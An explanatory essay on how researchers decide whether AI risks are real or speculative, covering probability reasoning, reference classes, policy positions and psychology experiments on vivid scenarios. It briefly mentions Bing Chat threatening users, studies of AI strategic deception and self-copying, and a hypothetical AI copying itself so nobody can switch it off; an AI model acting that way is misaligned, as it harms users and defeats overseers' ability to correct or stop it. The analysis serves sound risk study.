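# How AI researchers decide which AI risks are real, and the reasoning errors involved

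## What it means to call an AI risk real or speculative

People who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) call some of its risks real and work on them now, while putting off risks they call speculative or leaving them to somebody else. These judgments affect which research gets funded and which laws pass, but people differ widely in which risks they call real. They differ partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because they use "real" to mean different things.

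Researchers usually sort biased hiring software and loss of control over AI into different categories of risk. Companies use software to rank job applicants, and it can mark people down for their sex or race if it has learned from past decisions that did the same. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. According to the report, AI systems as of February 2026 lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously.

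Biased hiring software is an observed risk because this kind of harm has already happened and somebody has documented it. Loss of control over AI is an anticipated risk because people argue that the harm could happen, but nobody has documented it yet. Critics often call anticipated risks "speculative". The most serious anticipated risk is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

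### Four meanings of "real"

Someone who calls an AI risk real may mean that the harm has already happened, that we know how it would happen, that it is likely, or that the risk deserves effort now. A risk can be real in any one of these senses but not in another.

Bing Chat caused harm that people saw but could not explain. After Microsoft announced this web-browsing assistant in February 2023, users found that it sometimes turned aggressive and threatened them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that Microsoft never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind the behaviour. Help with biological weapons is the reverse case, where the mechanism is easy to explain but developers had no recorded attack to act on. A model could give a novice the laboratory instructions that used to take an expert. According to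 Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule this out.

People can disagree even about whether a risk has been observed. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which language models that had stopped voicing crude prejudice still attached subtler stereotypes to groups of people. They also quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford centre on geopolitics and technology, who saw no "massive evidence of issues in AI discrimination."

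When people judge how likely a risk is, they mistake thin evidence that it will happen for evidence that it won't. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control, including strategic deception and the ability to copy itself to other machines. It rated whether each study measured what it set out to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would carry over to real use. Its overall verdict on loss of control was "weakly plausible", which in its rating scheme means that supporting evidence exists but has serious flaws. The label sounds like a low probability, but it isn't an estimate of probability. The paper adds that strong evidence about the most dangerous properties may be out of reach, since no responsible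 researcher would run the realistic version of the test.

The word "likely" covers several questions. A brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. If asked for the chance of rolling a star, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. If asked how confident you can be that a star will come up, you might say 1/6, because only one of the six sides certainly has one. If asked whether a star could come up, you might say 4/6, because the three unseen sides might have stars too. All three answers are sensible, so two researchers who answer different questions can argue even when they agree about the die.

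The word "speculative" is also used in different ways. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, uses it for risks that nobody has observed. Uuk and colleagues use it where the studies are very weak or contradict each other, as with self-copying, on which they found two studies with opposing results. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, calls a risk speculative when we do not know whether the true risk is zero and further research could tell us. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it would. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because its probability mostly reflects uncertainty about future events, which observations made today are unlikely to resolve.

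Under that last definition, a speculative risk may well deserve work. People took the asteroid seriously even though it had a 98% chance of missing.

People often quantify a risk by starting with a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases. If 3 of every 100 drivers crashed last year, the base rate is 3%. The past cases are called the reference class, and somebody has to choose it. An insurer who compares a new customer with all drivers will set a different price from one who looks only at teenagers. Estimating from such records is called taking the outside view, while reasoning from the particulars, such as this driver's eyesight and this car's brakes, is called taking the inside view. When there are few records, analysts may use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting experts' judgements, often as probabilities. For example, a government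 might ask twenty volcanologists separately for the chance that a certain volcano erupts this year, then pool their answers.

### Two errors and a simple rule

Anyone judging an uncertain danger can raise a false alarm by treating something harmless as dangerous, or miss a warning by treating something dangerous as harmless. Policymakers therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to the danger.

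No policy avoids both errors for certain, so it makes sense to compare what they cost. Suppose a disaster would cost L and has probability p, and a precaution that costs C would prevent it completely. Without the precaution, the average loss is p × L. With it, you pay C and that is the end of the matter. So the precaution pays when p × L is greater than C, or in other words when

p > C / L

Suppose a precaution costs 1 (C) and prevents a loss of 1,000 (L). It is then worth buying if the probability of the disaster (p) is above 0.1%. Someone who is 99% sure the disaster will never come puts p at 1%, so their expected loss without the precaution is 10, ten times what the precaution costs. They should pay for it even though they correctly believe the money will probably be wasted. Paying for precautions against a hundred independent risks of this kind costs 100 and prevents, on average, one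 disaster worth 1,000, although the other 99 payments will look foolish afterwards.

Knowing that a danger is improbable is therefore not enough to decide whether to ignore it. "Improbable" means that its probability p is below about one half. The decision depends on how p compares with C/L, the cost of guarding against the danger divided by the loss it would cause, so it requires at least rough estimates of both.

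The rule does not justify every precaution, though. A precaution that removes only a tenth of the danger raises the threshold tenfold, to 1%, and one that costs 50 instead of 1 raises it to 5%. L must also be finite. If extinction is treated as infinitely bad, the threshold falls to zero, and any story with a nonzero chance of being true would justify any expense. Uuk and colleagues want a plausibility test because, they observe, societies would exhaust their resources if they tried to guard against every risk that somebody can imagine.

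The more serious problem is with the probability, p. Narayanan and Kapoor, again as the AI Futures Project quotes them, argue that nobody has a grounded probability of AI catastrophe, because there is no useful reference class or precise model, only personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. *Dark Speculation* (2025) goes further and argues that for frontier AI (the most capable systems), nobody can even list the events that would be assigned probabilities. These objections do limit the rule. If honest estimates range from 0.01% to 10%, they fall on both sides of a 0.1% threshold, so the rule cannot settle the question and gives no support for ignoring the risk.

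The remaining option is to gather information first. Research and reporting requirements cost far less than restrictions on an industry, so C is small and even a small p justifies them. Casper and colleagues want regulation to aim first at finding and studying AI risks, and they list 15 goals for doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with safety researchers about a great deal, also make reducing uncertainty a leading aim of policy. The main disagreement is about what else to do in the meantime.

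### Where the main camps stand

El Louadi, of the University of Tunis, wants policy to be based on harms that people can observe, and sorts AI risks into two levels. The "observable" level includes job displacement, the amplification of bias, and the concentration of power in a few firms. The "speculative" level includes misaligned superintelligence, meaning a machine far more able than people that pursues goals its makers did not intend, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly redesigns itself to become more capable. I. J. Good described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Sixty years later nobody had seen one, and El Louadi concludes that we should assign a low probability to near-term catastrophe. El Louadi also argues that talk of catastrophe diverts money and attention from present harms, lets the dominant firms present themselves as the only credible guardians of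 safety, and leads the public to tolerate present harms for the sake of averting a catastrophe.

Those costs are worth taking seriously and belong in C. The sixty years are much weaker evidence. Good expected the intelligence explosion to begin once machines could design machines better than human engineers could, so decades in which no machine came close are almost no evidence about what happens when one does. El Louadi's data end in 2025, and El Louadi grants that they do not rule out a later acceleration.

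El Louadi also applies the levels inconsistently, listing more than 300 million jobs "at risk" under observable impacts even though that figure is a forecast. Bengio and colleagues reported that early evidence showed no effect on overall employment, only signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations, such as writing. El Louadi also rates the concentration of power, an observed risk, as hard to do anything about, so even in this scheme a risk can be real in the sense of being observed and still be a poor candidate for action.

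Politicians have argued similarly. According to Casper and colleagues, several California members of Congress opposed a state AI bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, on the ground that it addressed future risks that nobody had observed. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, whom Casper and colleagues also quote, call for evidence too, but they demand a high standard only for "highly committal policy". This is close to the C/L rule, under which a more expensive measure needs a larger p to justify it.

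Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are normal. They think it may transform society, but over decades, because people and organisations take up new tools slowly. They regard catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They want governments to build resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover from it, and they oppose drastic measures that presuppose an uncontrollable superintelligence. Such measures, they argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal after all. In terms of the rule, they dispute C at least as much as p. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also from the Knight Institute, adds that resilience depends on ordinary policymaking done well, and that the US federal government is rigid and bad at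 this.

By November 2026 their emphasis had shifted. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change, and they call resilience the most neglected defence. But they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it, although El Louadi had set it aside as speculative a year earlier. In their first results, AI made rapid progress on tasks with easily checked answers, but expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced from open-ended research. These sceptics of fast change plan to repeat the tests regularly.

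Many safety researchers think it is a mistake to require observed harm before calling a risk real, because some harms leave no chance to learn from them. This argument predates modern AI. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, a National Academies text, describes how people used to manage risks by learning from mistakes, and calls that approach ill suited to risks with long latency or catastrophic potential, such as those from chemical carcinogens and nuclear power. A clean record can also mislead. Casper and colleagues point to the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before the launch that destroyed it in 1986.

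The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster AI progress than Narayanan and Kapoor do, disputes the category of speculative risk and denies that nuclear war and AI catastrophe differ in kind. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the prediction site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. Someone with perfect foreknowledge would give either event a probability of 0% or 100%, but everyone else has to argue about base rates and how far to depart from them. This seems right, though the two risks still differ in degree, since the group concedes that AI catastrophe is harder to forecast.

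They also argue that setting speculative risks aside would be reckless even if the category were coherent. Their example is the coronavirus in early March 2020, when the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought. "Growthers" extrapolated from the spread of the virus, while "base-raters" trusted that the world seldom changes quickly and thought the very bad scenarios unlikely. The growthers were right. The group acknowledges that one success picked afterwards proves little about worrying in general, and mentions the Halley's Comet scare of 1910. They reply that they are asking only for ordinary judgement under uncertainty, without assuming that enough uncertainty justifies acting as if safety were certain.

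*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes a middle position. It counts observed harms as evidence, along with predictions that rest on technical methods and historical experience. This standard would include some anticipated risks but not every imagined scenario.

Worry can also build up for reasons that have little to do with danger. Garfinkel (2022), in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, imagines a person who hears of several possible threats to human survival and gives each about a 10% chance of being genuine. If study could make a threat much clearer, there is about a 90% chance that the person would end up less worried. Some threats are hard to study, so the person's estimate for them stays at 10% while most of the others fall. Garfinkel suspects that this may largely explain why people who work on existential risk fear misaligned AI in particular.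 This does not show that they are irrational to fear it more than other risks, because a person who cannot get a clearer view has no reason to lower the estimate.

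## Putting a probability on something that has never happened

Garfinkel's imagined person gave each threat a 10% chance of being real before studying any of them. Statisticians call this starting figure a prior. People who hear a frightening argument often skip the prior and judge the danger by the argument alone. This is base-rate neglect, which means judging a case by its details while ignoring how often such outcomes occur.

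Suppose that 1% of the catastrophes people warn about are real dangers. You hear an argument for one of them, and it convinces you. Arguments this convincing exist for 90% of real dangers, but clever people can also produce them for 30% of unreal ones. Out of 1,000 warnings, 10 concern real dangers, and 9 of those come with a convincing argument. The other 990 are unreal, and 297 of those come with a convincing argument too. So you are looking at one of 306 convincing warnings, of which 9 are real, and the chance that yours is real is 2.9%. Bayes' rule does the same sum in one line:

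P(real | convincing) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99) ≈ 0.029

Suppose 1% of proposed dangers are real, and that convincing arguments exist for 90% of the real ones and 30% of the unreal ones. A convincing argument then raises the probability that a danger is real from 1% to about 3%, because a real danger is three times as likely to have one. Someone who answers 90% has confused this probability with the chance that a real danger comes with a convincing argument. If only 3% of unreal dangers had arguments this good, the answer would be 23%. So anyone impressed by a case for AI catastrophe should ask how good a case people could have made if the danger were imaginary.

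The danger still can't be ignored, because a 2.9% chance is far above the 0.1% at which the precaution in the earlier C/L example became worth taking. The 1% prior was also made up, and with a prior of 20% the same argument would give a 43% chance.

### "It has never happened"

The opposite error is to conclude that the probability is zero because AI has never wiped anyone out. No evidence can change an estimate that starts at exactly zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, and zero times any number is zero.

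Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a less drastic way to read a clean record. Suppose you begin with no idea how often something happens, so that every frequency from 0% to 100% seems equally likely. You then observe n cases, and the thing happens in s of them. Your probability that it will happen next time should be

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

If 50 technologies have produced no disasters, the rule gives 1/52, or about 1.9%. If 3,000 have produced none, it gives 1/3,002, or about 0.03%. An analyst who counts only major technologies will get something like the higher figure, which is nearly sixty times the figure for one who counts every patented gadget. This dependence on which cases are counted is called the reference-class problem.

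The rule treats the next case as typical of the set, but AI may not be. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* grants that, because most technologies have been harmless, we should have a low prior for AI destroying the world. But AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. Adding a thousand nutcrackers to the list would lower Laplace's figure even though we had learned nothing about AI, so counting technologies cannot settle the prior.

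A short record without disasters is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each major technology had a 2% chance of causing a disaster, there would still be a 36% chance that 50 of them caused none.

### Which past cases resemble AI?

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses people. These are some of the results for a fifty-year period:

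| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff estimated | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.94% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Near 0 to 58.5% | 2.29% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0 to 0.104% | 0.07% |
| Known threats such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |
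| New, far more capable species | Share of other species that die out | 0 to 67% | 6.69% |

AI most obviously belongs in the reference class of new technologies. However, someone has to decide which past inventions would have seemed threatening at the time, and because none of them caused human extinction, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. Freitas-Groff used (s + ½)/(n + 1), a close relative of Laplace's rule, where s is the number of extinctions in n cases. When n is large and s is zero, this gives roughly half the probability that Laplace's rule gives.

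AI is also software, and software fails often. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper on how risk calculations go wrong, mentions a bug in a search routine in the standard libraries of the Java programming language. The bug went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists. This supports the worry that a system can pass every ordinary test and still fail in extreme conditions. But most software faults are nuisances, so the defect rate is weak evidence about the chance of catastrophe. The record of AI systems so far has a similar weakness, and Freitas-Groff calls extrapolation from it tenuous.

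Analysts have plenty of data on industrial accidents and other mass-casualty events, and can use the small ones to estimate how often large ones should occur. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, tried this with a catalogue of over 13,000 terrorist attacks. The death tolls followed a neat curve, and extending it to the whole human population gave a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in 50 years. titotal advises against taking the figure seriously, because the data covered three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and the extrapolation added seven more. If the curve bent down very slightly, the answer would be a thousand times smaller. A similar exercise with deaths from AI would probably give a tiny number too, but it would describe today's systems, not the later ones that people fear.

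People who expect catastrophe usually prefer the reference class in which a more capable species or society displaces a weaker one. Many large animals died out soon after humans arrived. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* compares a superintelligence to the Normans, who turned a small initial base into lasting control over larger and older systems, and to the European powers that divided up Africa. This class matches the main argument for AI catastrophe, which is about a gap in capability. But engineers train AI systems and choose which ones to release, whereas mammoths had no influence on what humans were like. The historical examples are also hand-picked. A base rate would need every meeting between a stronger and a weaker society, including those that led to trade or had little effect. The rate would also apply only if a far more capable AI already existed and pursued its own aims, so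 it must be multiplied by the probability of those conditions.

Freitas-Groff's reference classes give prior probabilities of extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Critics call this sort of exercise "reference-class tennis" because each side can always respond with another class. Freitas-Groff replies that it at least shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low number.

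Averaging does not solve the problem, because there is more than one way to average. Suppose two advisers you trust equally put a risk at 10% and 0.01%. The ordinary average is about 5%, but the geometric mean (the square root of the two multiplied together) is about 0.3%. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates argues that ordinary averages mislead when estimates differ this much. Bates chained together conditional probabilities to get a best estimate of 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, and thought the true risk was more likely than not to be under 3%. Even if Bates is right, you may still need the ordinary average to make a decision. If you think each adviser is equally likely to be correct, there is a 50% chance that the risk is 10%, so your expected loss depends on the 5% average.

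Multiplying a chain of probabilities can also give the wrong answer if the steps aren't independent. titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of the Republican nomination, by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. But a candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than he looked, so his chances at the later stages go up. A chain about AI can have the same problem if its steps have a common cause.

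### A record kept by survivors

Laplace's rule assumes that if a disaster had happened, it would be in the count, but after human extinction nobody would be left to count it.

If a technology killed everyone on nine out of ten planets where someone invented it, historians on the surviving planets would find no extinctions in their histories. They would find the same if the technology were harmless. Because every historian would make this observation under either theory, it can't help them choose between the two, and Bayes' rule leaves the odds unchanged.

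Physicists made this mistake when assessing the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Some people feared it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. The physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions throughout the universe, many of them more violent, and the Earth and Moon were still here. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that anyone able to consider the question must be on a planet that has survived, however common such disasters were. They repaired the argument with evidence about when planets form. If such disasters were common, most observers would be on planets that formed early, and the Earth formed fairly late. They calculated that the risk was under one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues note that by then the collider had been running for five years, with a flawed report as its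 safety justification.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, and on some views survival counts as evidence of safety. Either way, the problem affects only outcomes that leave no observers. Survivors record lesser disasters, near misses and the extinction of other species, so analysts can learn from these.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Suppose an expert calculates that a disaster has one chance in a million. The figure holds only if the expert's argument is sound. Ord and colleagues therefore split the total risk of a disaster X into two parts:

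P(X) = P(X | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(X | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and the risk is 1 in 100 when it does, the total risk has two components. The case where the argument is sound contributes almost exactly one in a million. The case where it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/100, which is ten in a million. The total is about eleven in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility that the expert made a mistake.

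A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the top ones do, and many flawed papers never get retracted. They sort the flaws by where they occur:

- **Theory:** Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating.
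- **Model:** The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15.
- **Calculation:** NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

The RHIC safety argument had about 30 steps. If each had just a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be about 0.3%, far higher than the two-in-a-billion yearly risk that the argument arrived at. The problem is worse for smaller estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster, but nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake.

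The remedy is to use several independent arguments. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Mangano and Steven Giddings did something like this for the same collider. They argued that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones probably couldn't lose their electric charge, which the dangerous scenario required them to do, and that even stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

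The hardest number to choose is the risk if the argument is flawed. A mistake in a proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous. titotal describes a friend, Ed, who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of a huge Yellowstone eruption in the next 50 years below 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's 5% is roughly 700 times too high. The formula needs the probability you would have given if you had never heard the argument, and to estimate that you have to choose a reference class again.

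Ord and colleagues point out that the formula also lowers very high estimates. Suppose someone argues that AI catastrophe is 99% certain, but the argument has a 30% chance of being flawed, and without it they would have said 5%. The formula gives 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3, or about 71%. An estimate near 10% might hardly change, so the formula matters most to people who are nearly certain either way.

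### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not use probabilities of AI extinction at all. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting similar cases, by deducing it from a trusted theory, or by having a record of good judgement. Astronomers can combine counting and theory for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should occur. Narayanan and Kapoor think neither counting nor theory is available for AI.

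Researchers therefore have to rely on judgement. In one tournament, estimates from AI experts near the top of their group's range were at least a hundred times higher than those from superforecasters near the bottom of theirs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states that there is no standard method for calculating "p(doom)", the popular name for a person's probability of AI catastrophe, and that people mean different things by "doom".

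Even if forecasters agreed on a probability, they could all be wrong. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates from 241 language models from 33 developers. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, while those of human AI researchers had ranged from 0% to 100%. Models learn from overlapping collections of text, so they may agree only because they absorbed the same opinions.

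Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good record on other questions would not help, because scoring barely penalizes forecasters who exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and only slightly. It would take about a hundred million questions to distinguish that difference from luck under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

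This overstates the difficulty, which depends on mixing a few rare events with many ordinary ones. If both forecasters answered questions only about one-in-a-million events, the cautious one would expect five of them to happen in every 500 questions and would almost certainly see none. Such a test can identify a forecaster who habitually inflates small risks. It is much harder to show that skill at these questions carries over to AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger on that point.

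Their conclusion is narrower than the title suggests. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a reason they could accept, and that a forecaster's hunch isn't one. They do not object in principle to probabilities for one-off events, and they welcome forecasts of AI progress. They discuss at length why forecasters might exaggerate the risk, but set aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate it, arguing that whoever calls for restrictions carries the burden of proof.

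Molly Hickman, a forecaster who had worked on the tournament's follow-up study, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. The word "negligible" also implies a probability, but readers can't tell which one. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves use numbers when they want to be clear. The US regulator Lina Khan had called a 15% p(doom) optimistic, and they remark that this is about a thousand times what they would call optimistic, which implies a figure near 0.015%.

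Hickman gives an example in which, perhaps unintentionally, the figures contradict each other. A sceptic puts the probability of AI catastrophe at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and says that such an attack would raise the estimate to one in a thousand. But a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand implies a current probability of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's stated estimate. Nobody could have spotted the contradiction if the sceptic had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worrying" instead of giving numbers.

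Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that a probability isn't meant to show how much evidence lies behind it. A fair coin and a coin biased in some unknown direction both have a 50% chance of heads, though you know much more about the fair one. This is a good answer to people who think such probabilities are meaningless. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with it, but they object to how governments then use the number.

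*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the strongest reply, arguing that a government cannot avoid rough and contested probabilities when doing nothing is itself one of the options. The engineers who warned against launching Challenger had no large trials to draw on either. Aryeh Englander made a related point in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's earlier name. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Englander asked how they know this if nobody can estimate that risk.

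They don't give a good answer to that in the essay. Their argument against relying on a single figure such as 10% is sound, but it applies equally to a figure near zero. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun assess the danger so differently that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. The disagreement does not show which set is wrong.

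*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends expressing this kind of doubt as a range of probabilities and comparing the ends of the range with familiar events. For example, an assessor might say that a failure is at least as likely as two coin tosses both landing heads and at most as likely as one toss landing heads, or between 25% and 50%. A government can then look for measures that make sense across the whole range. Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies of this kind, but add that they should help even if the risk is negligible. Englander would also require them to help if the risk is high.

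### The analyst who refuses to speculate

Estimating a range still requires a list of things that might go wrong. *Dark Speculation* proposes a way to build one and tries to show mathematically what an analyst loses without it. The method is based on the US government's terrorism insurance programme, in which officials write scenarios for attacks that have never happened and insurers separately estimate what each would cost them. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. The paper proposes running this exercise repeatedly for AI, with insurers also estimating each scenario's probability.

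The mathematics divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined, and those nobody has thought of yet. Each kind of catastrophe strikes at random with an average yearly rate λ and does average damage ξ, so the expected yearly loss is λ × ξ. An analyst who refuses to speculate sees all the observed catastrophes but picks up each imagined one only with probability π, perhaps from the news. Compared with the speculator, this analyst's estimate is off by

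(π − 1) × λ × ξ

added up over all the imagined risks. Since π is less than 1, the error is always an underestimate. Suppose speculators imagine an AI-assisted attack that would cost $400 billion and expect one every 200 years. That is $2 billion a year. If π is 0.25, the unspeculative analyst counts only $0.5 billion of it.

The paper also proves that an analyst who doesn't speculate will underestimate how widely losses could vary. Most of this underestimate comes from rare, enormous losses, because the formula for variance squares the damage. The paper further proves that if the analyst gradually picks up ideas from other people, speculation is most useful in the early rounds.

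These results are correct but prove less than they seem to. The model measures the analyst's error against the speculator's estimate rather than the true loss, so the main result shows only that leaving out some losses makes the total smaller. If the attack really happens once in 20,000 years, the true expected loss is $0.02 billion a year, and the analyst who refused to speculate is much closer to it than the speculator is. The paper's formulas rule out this kind of systematic exaggeration by assuming that errors in estimating the damage average out to zero.

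The paper considers over-anxious speculators separately, and accepts that ignoring them can sometimes prevent a false alarm. It also accepts that real disasters tend to come in clusters, and that a misaligned AI might deliberately choose a method nobody had imagined. To guard against exaggeration, it keeps the people who write the stories apart from the people who estimate their probability, so that sceptical underwriters can give a lurid story a low probability. That should help, but it assumes the underwriters have evidence to check the story against. They can look up property values and the record of past bombings for the Atlanta bomb, but for an AI that escapes human control they would have to start from a reference class, and they would disagree about which one.

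## Experiments on how vivid detail and wording change risk judgements

The underwriters in that scheme would read a story about an escaped AI before estimating its probability, and a good story alone can raise the estimate. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s, along with the opposite mistake of overlooking a danger because nobody has described it. Both are forms of concreteness bias, the tendency to give a risk too much weight because it is easy to picture or too little because it is abstract. Most of the experiments concern illnesses, accidents and politics, so applying their results to AI requires some care.

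### Why a longer story can seem more likely

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, told 142 students about Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the feminist bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. For any two statements A and B,

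P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Ranking a combination as more likely than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy. The students seem to have judged how well each description fitted Linda, and the extra detail improved the fit.

The same thing happened in July 1982, when Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group's average was 0.47%, over three times the first group's 0.14%, even though its scenario required an additional event. Similarly, students gave a 2.2% chance to a flood from any cause, anywhere in North America, drowning more than 1,000 people, but a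 3.1% chance to an earthquake in California causing a flood that deadly.

The invasion and the earthquake make the stories more convincing because they supply a cause. Relations probably would collapse if the Soviet Union invaded Poland. Tversky and Kahneman think this high conditional probability raises people's estimate that both events will happen, even though the invasion itself is unlikely. Adding a motive has the same effect. When students ranked what the police might learn about a suspect, 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. This rose to 50% when the statement added that he killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police.

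AI scenarios are full of such causes and motives. "An AI copies itself to other computers so that nobody can switch it off" is more gripping than "an AI copies itself to other computers", but it can't be more probable. The motive may still be useful because it shows how the event could happen. A reader who had never thought of a reason for an AI to copy itself may sensibly raise their estimate of the probability of copying in general, but it would be a mistake to rate the detailed version as more probable than the general one.

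Some critics think the students misread the question, perhaps taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. When Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Gigerenzer (1991) objected that most of these supposed errors break no law of probability, because on one respectable view probabilities apply only to repeated events and not to a single person such as Linda.

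That objection does not easily explain how people bet. Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered $25 to anyone whose chosen sequence came up in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green in front, so it could win only if the shorter one would have won too. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, apparently because the extra green made it look more typical of a mostly green die.

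As Gigerenzer's emphasis on repeated events suggests, people make fewer of these mistakes when asked to count cases. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were also over 55, 65% of students wrongly gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many out of 100 men, only 25% did. This wording is hard to use for AI risk, because nobody can easily picture 100 planets on which people build advanced AI. The experimenters also chose problems that they expected people to get wrong, so the percentages don't measure how often people make this mistake in ordinary life.

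### Dangers that nobody has listed

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler explained both halves of concreteness bias by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. People usually judge an event more likely when its parts are listed, and less likely when the parts of the alternative are listed. In one experiment, people put the chance that a death in the United States was due to natural causes at 58%. Others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%.

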